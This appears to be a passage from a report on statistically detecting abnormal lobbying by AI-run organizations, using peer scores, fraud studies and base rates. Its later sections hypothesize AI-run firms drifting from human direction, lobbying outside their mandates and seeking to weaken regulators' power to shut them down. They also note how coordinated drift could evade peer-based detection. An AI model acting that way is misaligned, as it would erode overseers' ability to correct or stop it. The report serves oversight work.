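The quarter constant removes the average effect of a busy legislative period, but a bill affects some companies far more than others. The regression can include this difference:

ln(spending) = earlier terms + θ × exposure × event + residual

Here "event" is 1 while Congress is considering the bill and 0 otherwise, and "exposure" measures how much the bill matters to the company. Suppose exposure is the share of sales that the bill would affect, and θ, estimated from peers' spending, is 0.8. If the bill would affect half of a company's sales, its expected spending is 49 percent above its usual level (e^0.4 = 1.49). If the company doubled its spending, it would be only 34 percent above the expected amount.

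Exposure is difficult to measure. Buzard, Canen and Saiegh estimated companies' exposure to policy uncertainty around the 2020 presidential election, using investors' expectations of how much share returns would vary afterwards. This method only works for companies with traded shares. For the event itself, *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) used an algorithm to distinguish bills that attract lobbying from those that don't. A similar algorithm could show whether a quarter had many bills of the kind companies usually lobby on, without relying on the filings of the company under review.

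These adjustments can also remove the activity an observer wants to find. If an AI-run organization persuaded a legislator to introduce a bill, an observer who treated the bill as an outside event would count the spending that produced it as normal. The adjustment for size has the same weakness. If Huneeus and Kim are right about how lobbying affects revenue, a company that doubled its lobbying would eventually have 23 percent more revenue and, with an elasticity of 1, a 23 percent higher expected lobbying budget. It would then appear to spend 1.6 times the normal amount rather than twice.

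Issue codes need their own score. One simple measure uses the share of peers that listed the same code in the same quarter, p:

rarity of an issue = −ln(p)

Suppose a company reports lobbying on taxes, trade and copyright, and 80, 60 and 4 percent of its peers, respectively, do the same. If rarity is the negative natural logarithm of each share, the values are 0.22, 0.51 and 3.22, so copyright stands out even if the company's spending is normal. One rare issue means little on its own, but several that persist and have no obvious link to the company's business would be more informative.

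Campaign contributions need a separate score too. In Hill and colleagues' sample, only about half of the companies that lobbied between 1998 and 2011 also gave through a PAC. Lobbying budgets are also much larger than contributions, so adding the two together could hide an unusual pattern of contributions.

### Small groups, new companies and shared changes

An ordinary company has a 1-in-10 chance of ranking first in a group of ten, and an observer would need about 100 companies to identify the top 1 percent by rank. A small group also makes the expected budget uncertain. With five peers and a standard deviation of 1.1 log points, the standard error of their average is 0.49 log points, so the estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 1.6.

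An observer can reduce this uncertainty by borrowing information from other industries. After adjusting for sales, the estimate for a small industry becomes a weighted average:

estimate = w × industry average + (1 − w) × average of all industries

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of peers, σ is the standard deviation among companies within an industry, and τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between industries. If σ is 1.1 and τ is 0.5, an industry with five peers gets a weight of 0.51 and one with 50 peers gets 0.91. The observer should also leave the company under review out of the baseline. In a group of six, including a company that spent ten times as much as each of the others would raise its own expected budget by 47 percent.

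A company that has just started to lobby has no past spending to compare, and comparing it with more experienced peers can hide unusual first-year spending. If it spent $200,000 in its first year, that would be typical of the newcomers Kerr and colleagues followed once they had several years' experience, but nearly three times what those newcomers spent when they started. Adding a constant for the number of years since a company's first filing corrects this. An organization with no sales also needs another measure of size, such as operating costs.

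The hardest change to detect is one that all the peers share. Issue One found that 11 large technology and AI companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, about 10 percent more than a year earlier. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that AI and semiconductor companies had also raised their spending in the third quarter of 2025. The quarter constant absorbs any such rise, so the rise counts as normal. If every company in a group tripled its lobbying, the constant would rise by 1.10 and no company's residual would change.

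If companies in a peer group all change their lobbying at the same time, each can still look normal beside the others. To detect such a change, the observer can also calculate expected spending from an earlier period, adjusted only for inflation and sales growth. The residual of each company that tripled its budget would then be 1.10 higher. This check would matter if many AI-run organizations used the same underlying model and changed their lobbying together. Keeping human-run companies in the peer group would also help reveal the change.

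### What happened when accountants tried something similar

Accounting researchers use residuals to look for manipulated profits. In 1991, Jennifer Jones studied American companies that were asking the government for protection from imports and so had a reason to make their profits look low. She examined their accruals, the difference between reported profit and the cash the business brings in. A company that sells goods on credit, for example, records the profit before it receives the money.

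Some accruals are normal, and the Jones model predicts them from a company's growth and equipment. With every item divided by the previous year's assets,

accruals = a × (1 / assets) + b × change in sales + c × property and equipment + residual

Researchers call the residual "abnormal accruals" and treat a large value as a possible sign of manipulation. Jones fitted the equation to each company's own past data, while later studies more often fitted it to companies in the same industry and year. These two approaches correspond to the two lobbying scores.

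An honest company can also have a large residual. Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets, its sales grow by $300 million, and b is 0.10. The growth should add $30 million to its accruals. But the company grew by giving customers longer to pay, so its accruals rose by $60 million. The extra $30 million, or 3 percent of assets, looks like manipulation even though every invoice is real.

In 1995, Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney tested the Jones model and several alternatives. The models gave false signals too often for companies with extreme financial performance and were poor at detecting manipulation of a realistic size.

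Growth can distort a lobbying score in the same way. If a company's sales and lobbying both triple in a year, an observer who uses the previous year's sales, as Kerr and colleagues did, will find that it spends three times the expected amount. In the invented example, that alone puts the company at the 84th percentile, so this method would tend to make the most successful AI-run organizations look the most suspicious.

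### Testing the score against known misconduct

Lobbying research does not seem to have a standard measure of abnormal spending comparable with the Jones model. The closest published test is in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, where Yu and Yu (2008) studied 205 large corporate frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. They compared companies' lobbying from the start of a fraud until its detection with lobbying by other companies and with the same companies' lobbying at other times.

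| Comparison | During a fraud | Otherwise | Difference | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With other companies that lobby | $3.48 million a year | $1.97 million | $1.51 million | $457,000 |
| With the same company at other times | $2.08 million a year | $1.61 million | $470,000 | $455,000 |

The adjusted figure in the first row allows for size, industry, year and the ratio of market value to book value. These factors account for about 70 percent of the unadjusted gap, so most of the apparent excess came from the kind of company involved. The second row covers the 57 fraudulent companies that lobbied, and its adjusted figure allows for the year and lasting differences between companies. Yu and Yu's later published version reports the same unadjusted gaps of 77 and 29 percent.

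Both methods found an excess of about the same size, which is encouraging, but these are group averages, and the budgets of fraudulent and other companies overlap a great deal. Lincoln reports a standard deviation of about $2.3 million for lobbying budgets in Yu and Yu's sample. Even if the adjustments removed half of that variance, an extra $457,000 would be only about 0.28 standard deviations. If the adjusted budgets followed a bell curve, a threshold that flagged 5 percent of other companies would catch only about 9 percent of the fraudulent ones. Real budgets are skewed, so the 9 percent is rough, but the score would clearly miss most frauds.

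The test also depends on knowing which companies committed fraud. Yu and Yu found that frauds at companies that lobbied took 117 days longer to detect on average, and regulators were the first to detect 12 percent of them, compared with 19 percent at companies that did not lobby. If lobbying helps hide fraud, some of the heaviest spenders will be wrongly counted as companies that did not commit fraud, which makes the measured gap too small. Slower detection also means heavy spenders contribute more years to the fraud group, which could make the gap between companies too large.

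Firms in some industries are also more likely to be caught. *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) treats misconduct as easier to expose in health care, drugs and aircraft manufacturing, because whistleblowers there can receive part of any money recovered. Drug and defense companies also lobby heavily. A score that did not adjust for industry could seem to predict misconduct when it only reflected which industries have more people reporting it.

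Results from auditing suggest that comparing a company with similar ones works better than checking one figure at a time. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026) tested 18 ways of finding suspicious financial statements, each of which picked out 20 companies a year. In the best result, 12 of the 20 had misinformation in their statements. A method that compares each company with the companies most similar to it did best in four of the five years, while one that examines each item separately did poorly in all five. This is a reason to judge a firm's lobbying spending, growth and issues together, though nobody has shown that the result applies to lobbying.

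A regulator's inspection records could provide another test. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that companies use political spending to show a regulator that they are willing to fight its decisions. In their model, large donors can comply less with the rules than small donors do. An observer could check whether companies with high scores later fail random inspections more often than peers with low scores. The inspections would need to be random because a regulator that chose whom to inspect might avoid companies that had intimidated it, leaving them with the cleanest records.

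## What would make an AI-run organization's political activity unusual?

Comparing a firm's lobbying with its peers' shows how far it is from normal, but not whether people are still directing the firm. An AI-run organization could spend five times as much as its peers because its owners told it to, or spend a normal amount on aims that no person chose.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

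Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy and the state even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. They say companies and governments serve people fairly well today because people vote and choose what to buy, and because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, institutions would need people less. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

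Lobbying is one way companies turn economic power into political power. A company that replaces its staff with AI might earn more, spend some of the money lobbying for rules that make further replacement easier, and then earn more again. Competition would push other companies to do the same, even if nobody intended the final result, because a firm that insisted on human review of every decision would be slower than its rivals.

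Owning the companies would not guarantee that people kept power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy owned most of the wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The analogy is loose, since the entrepreneurs were people too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If mass unemployment or political conflict interrupted that progress, people might stop losing influence well before they lost control.

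Another objection appears in the discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, where one participant claims that nobody would know what to do even if technical safety work fully succeeded. Someone disputes this in a reply, pointing to corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from human interests even while each AI system followed its own instructions. Corrigible systems would certainly help, but people would have to notice the drift and want to correct it.

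The paper describes incentives but doesn't measure their strength, so its conclusion about human extinction is hard to assess. Using lobbying as a baseline requires only the weaker claim that an organization can start pursuing political aims that no responsible person chose. This claim is easier to believe because human managers already pursue political aims that their shareholders didn't choose.

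### Which organizations to compare it with

No AI-run organization appears to have a lobbying record yet. But one could be in the federal lobbying register without anyone noticing, because the form has no question about whether people or software run the client.

The first AI-run organizations may come from Delaware, which wants to let AI set up and run a business with only one human involved (Cawley, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, 2026). On October 26, 2026, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer asked Delaware's governor for documents about the planned "Artificial Intelligence Company" (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

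Until AI-run companies have a history of their own, the natural comparison is still human-run firms in the same industry, many of which now lobby on AI. Lobbyists reported representing 774 organizations on AI issues in 2025, up from about 150 in 2020, according to an OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus*. From 2023 to 2024, the number of these organizations rose by 64 percent in health care and 96 percent in finance, insurance and real estate, so an AI-run insurer would not be unusual just for lobbying on AI rules.

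Other trucking companies are a better baseline for an AI-run trucking company than AI developers are, because developers sell AI systems and the trucking company only uses them. If it spent $500,000 on lobbying in six months, that would be far less than Anthropic's $3.53 million but could still be five times what other trucking companies spend. Developers also have unusually broad interests. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted by PYMNTS, compares AI with semiconductors for export controls, telecoms for infrastructure, defense for procurement and social media for liability.

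The third option is the organization's own mandate, meaning whatever its owners have told it to do in a charter, a board resolution or written instructions. If the trucking company's owners authorized $300,000 of lobbying for higher truck weight limits, and it spent the $300,000 opposing audits of AI-run companies instead, its budget would look normal but its lobbying would fall outside the mandate. A mandate is still a useful baseline when every peer has drifted the same way. It is less useful when it is vague, because an instruction to "protect the company's interests" would permit almost anything.

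An AI-run organization's political activity should first be compared with its mandate, because the worry is that humans may not be directing it. It can then be compared with the activity of industry peers to see whether people running a similar business would have done the same thing.

### Most flags would be wrong

Suppose one of the 766 listed companies that lobbied in 2017 had drifted from human direction, and that a yearly test wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary firms and catches half of the drifted ones:

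765 × 0.01 = 7.65 false alarms

1 × 0.5 = 0.5 correct flags

0.5 / (0.5 + 7.65) = about 6 percent

About 94 of every 100 flags would therefore fall on ordinary firms. The test would still help an overseer decide where to look. A firm picked at random has a 0.13 percent chance of being the drifted one, and a flag raises that chance about 47-fold. The overseer would also have only eight firms to check each year instead of 766. But punishing every flagged firm would nearly always mean punishing an ordinary one, and passing the test would only halve a firm's chance of being the drifted one.

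The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Situation | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drifted firm, as above | 7.65 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Twenty drifted firms | 7.46 | 10 | 57% |
| One drifted firm, with a stricter test that wrongly flags 0.1% and catches a fifth | 0.77 | 0.2 | 21% |
| One drifted firm, flags in two years running, errors unrelated | 0.08 | 0.25 | 77% |
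| One drifted firm, flags in two years running, half of false alarms repeat | 3.83 | 0.25 | 6% |

Waiting for a second flag works only if the errors in the two years are unrelated. They probably aren't, because firms that spend heavily one year usually do so the next. If half of the false alarms repeat, the second year adds nothing. A different kind of evidence would help more than another year of the same kind.

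### Would spending have exposed human misconduct?

The assumption that a test could catch half of the drifted firms has no data behind it. The nearest evidence is the gap that Yu and Yu found between average lobbying of $3.48 million a year during a fraud and $1.97 million otherwise. On the logarithmic scale of the peer score, it is

ln(3.48 / 1.97) = 0.57 log points

The medians, $2.87 million and $1.16 million, are 0.91 log points apart, while the average gap after adjusting for size and industry is $457,000, or only about 0.21 log points.

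Whether these gaps are large depends on how much ordinary firms differ. The middle half of the firms not in a fraud period spent between $680,000 and $2.32 million. If the logarithms of their budgets follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is

ln(2.32 / 0.68) / 1.349 = 0.91 log points

Adjusting for size and industry also removes some of this scatter. These adjustments explain 39 percent of the variation in dollar spending. If they explained the same share of the variation in the logarithm of spending, the remaining standard deviation would be about 0.71. The next table shows how many drifted organizations a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary firms would catch if drifted organizations stood out only as much as fraudulent firms did.

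| Measure of the gap | Size in log points | Gap in standard deviations | Share caught | Share of flags that are right, with one drifted firm in 766 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, adjusted | 0.21 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.3% |
| Averages, unadjusted | 0.57 | 0.6 | 4% | 0.6% |
| Medians, unadjusted | 0.91 | 1.0 | 9% | 1.2% |

These rates are rough because budgets don't follow a bell curve exactly, but all three are far below one half. The test would catch half of the drifted firms only if they spent about eight times as much as ordinary firms, or about five times as much after the adjustments. Lincoln's sample has roughly twice as much scatter, which would weaken the signal further.

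Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud, shows that a guilty firm's lobbying budget can look ordinary. Yu and Yu report that it had spent more than $5 million on lobbyists since 1997, or roughly $1 million a year, which is a little below the $1.17 million median in their sample. The number of states where it lobbied was much more unusual. By 2002 Enron had registered to lobby in 28 states, while the average business in a study that Lincoln cites had registered in 1.6. A national energy company has good reasons to lobby in many states, so this wouldn't have proved wrongdoing, but it would have been a better reason to look closer than the budget.

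### FirstEnergy and the federal register

In July 2021 FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had paid public officials in return for official action. Over about three years, roughly $60 million went to Generation Now, a nonprofit secretly controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House. Householder helped pass a 2019 law that made electricity customers pay more than $1 billion to support two nuclear plants owned by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. The company also admitted paying $4.3 million to a man who was about to become Ohio's top utility regulator, in return for his help in office.

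Federal lobbying reports would almost certainly not have revealed any of this. Householder was a state official, so lobbying him fell outside the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Even under the tax definition, the company's total would not have listed spending on Ohio or on a nonprofit separately. A company is also unlikely to report a bribe as lobbying. Generation Now did not have to name its donors because it was a "social welfare" group.

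The payments came to about $20 million a year, more than Amazon reported for federal lobbying in 2025. A peer score would have flagged them easily if the federal reports had included them, so better statistics on those reports would not have helped. An overseer needed to see the company's payment records and ask what the money was for.

### Did a responsible person authorize it?

The first question about an AI-run organization's lobbying is whether someone with authority knew about it and approved its aim. Public filings are little help in answering this. For example, Yu and Yu reproduce a General Electric report covering $8.44 million of lobbying in the first half of 2004. The company's manager of federal government relations signed it, which shows who vouched for the report but not who decided to lobby.

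An auditor or regulator with access to internal records could check the approval log. It should show who approved the campaign, when, what text they saw and how much they allowed the organization to spend. The times matter because approval can become a formality. Someone who approves 2,000 messages in two hours has spent an average of under four seconds on each. This could happen under Delaware's plan, since one person might have to approve everything.

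A missing approval isn't necessarily a sign of a problem, because boards at human-run companies don't approve every meeting either, and lobbyists often work under standing instructions. The auditor should therefore check whether a person wrote those instructions, whether the activity stayed within them, and whether that person could have stopped it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking both the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount AI spends without supervision. In an AI-run organization, that share is high by definition, so the amount of unsupervised spending is more informative.

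### Does it serve the owners' stated interests?

An AI-run trucking company that lobbies for cheaper electricity for data centers needs to explain why. It might have a good reason, such as running its own servers or backing another company's bill in return for support on truck weights. The federal form doesn't record which side a company took, so an observer would need the company's position papers and draft amendments. The observer would also need its written mandate and any forecast of the benefit it made before it started, because a justification written afterwards is much weaker evidence.

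Human managers can fail this test too. In Yu and Yu's sample, insiders at fraudulent firms that lobbied sold an average of $440 million in shares before the fraud came out, compared with $117 million at those that did not lobby. After controls for size and industry, the gap was about $380 million. Slower detection at firms that lobbied gave insiders more time to sell.

Lobbying can pass this test and still do harm. Kulveit and colleagues cite Leggett's argument that where the law is weak, companies can be legally obliged to harm people if shareholders would profit. FirstEnergy could have passed both this test and the previous one while the scheme was running, because senior executives took part and the subsidy was worth a lot to the company.

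### Does it target the organization's own overseers?

FirstEnergy's payment to an incoming regulator would have failed this third test. But most contact with an overseer is innocent, because a regulated company has to talk to its regulator about licenses, inspections and new rules. Yu and Yu report that, over six years, about 300 corporations and organizations even tried to influence investigations by the Government Accountability Office, the government's auditor.

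The timing of an organization's contacts with officials and the share that goes to each agency are more useful for spotting unusual activity than whether it contacts officials at all. If similar firms direct about 40 percent of their official contacts to their main regulator, an AI-run organization that directs 45 percent there is ordinary. If its share jumps to 90 percent the week after an inspector reports a fault, it may be answering the inspector's questions or trying to get the finding dropped. The regulator can tell which by comparing its meeting logs and correspondence with the list of open cases. It should also check whether the officials involved received anything of value, such as job offers, gifts, or payments to groups they control.

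Outsiders can do only part of this, because US filings name agencies but not individual officials.

### Does it try to weaken the power to correct or stop it?

The most important of the four tests is whether the organization tries to weaken the power to suspend its license, replace its managers or switch off its systems. Weakening that power makes every later mistake harder to fix, whereas an organization that wins an exemption from one rule is still subject to all the others. An organization that had drifted from its intended aims would have a reason to do this whatever its new aims were, because almost any aim is easier to pursue if nobody can interrupt it.

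An AI-run organization may have good reason to criticize a regulator's power over it. Suppose a bill would let a regulator shut down any AI system within an hour, and an AI-run company that schedules ambulances asks for a backup service to be running first. That request protects patients and leaves the regulator in control. If the company instead asks that only a court be able to order a shutdown, after a hearing that takes months, the change would remove the power in any case where speed matters. An observer can tell the two requests apart by listing who could stop the organization, and how quickly, before and after the proposed change. The evidence is in draft amendments, public comments, testimony and court filings, and much of it is public.

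Companies run by people also oppose new controls. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the *Financial Times* that the industry's lobbying has been as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support, PYMNTS reports. An AI developer's opposition to an AI bill is therefore weak evidence that its political activity is unusual. The same opposition from a trucking company would be stronger evidence, and stronger still if the company sought an amendment that protected only itself.

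Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary firms try to weaken the power to stop them, so we can only guess how strong this sign is. If drifted organizations did it ten times as often as ordinary ones, finding it at a firm that already had a 6 percent chance of having drifted would raise that chance to about 40 percent. That would justify a full investigation, though the firm would still probably be an ordinary one. An overseer could start estimating the rate among ordinary firms now by counting such amendments in past rulemakings.

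### When harmful influence looks ordinary

Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason to doubt the assumption behind all of these comparisons, that ordinary conduct is reassuring. Companies run by people have often lobbied governments to act against the public interest, as the tobacco industry did for decades. An AI-run organization could do serious harm simply by copying them, perhaps more effectively, and its conduct would still look normal compared with that of its peers.

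The same problem applies to a whole economy. Suppose 200 firms each spend $1 million a year on lobbying, and people choose the aims at 190 of them. Ten years later, each firm's spending is the same, but people choose the aims at only 60. The share of lobbying money that people direct has fallen from 95 to 30 percent, yet no firm's score has changed. Kulveit and colleagues propose studying AI's part in lobbying directly, which could reveal such a change but would require a new question on the disclosure form about who set the aims.

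It is fair to penalize the same conduct equally whoever runs the firm, but the risk is not the same, because people inside a company can refuse to take part or report what they see. Employees and outside parties such as suppliers and customers were the first to expose 28 of the 205 frauds in Yu and Yu's sample, and directors, officers and new managers exposed another 24, which together make up a quarter of the total. An AI-run organization with one human in it would have far fewer people who could refuse or report misconduct.
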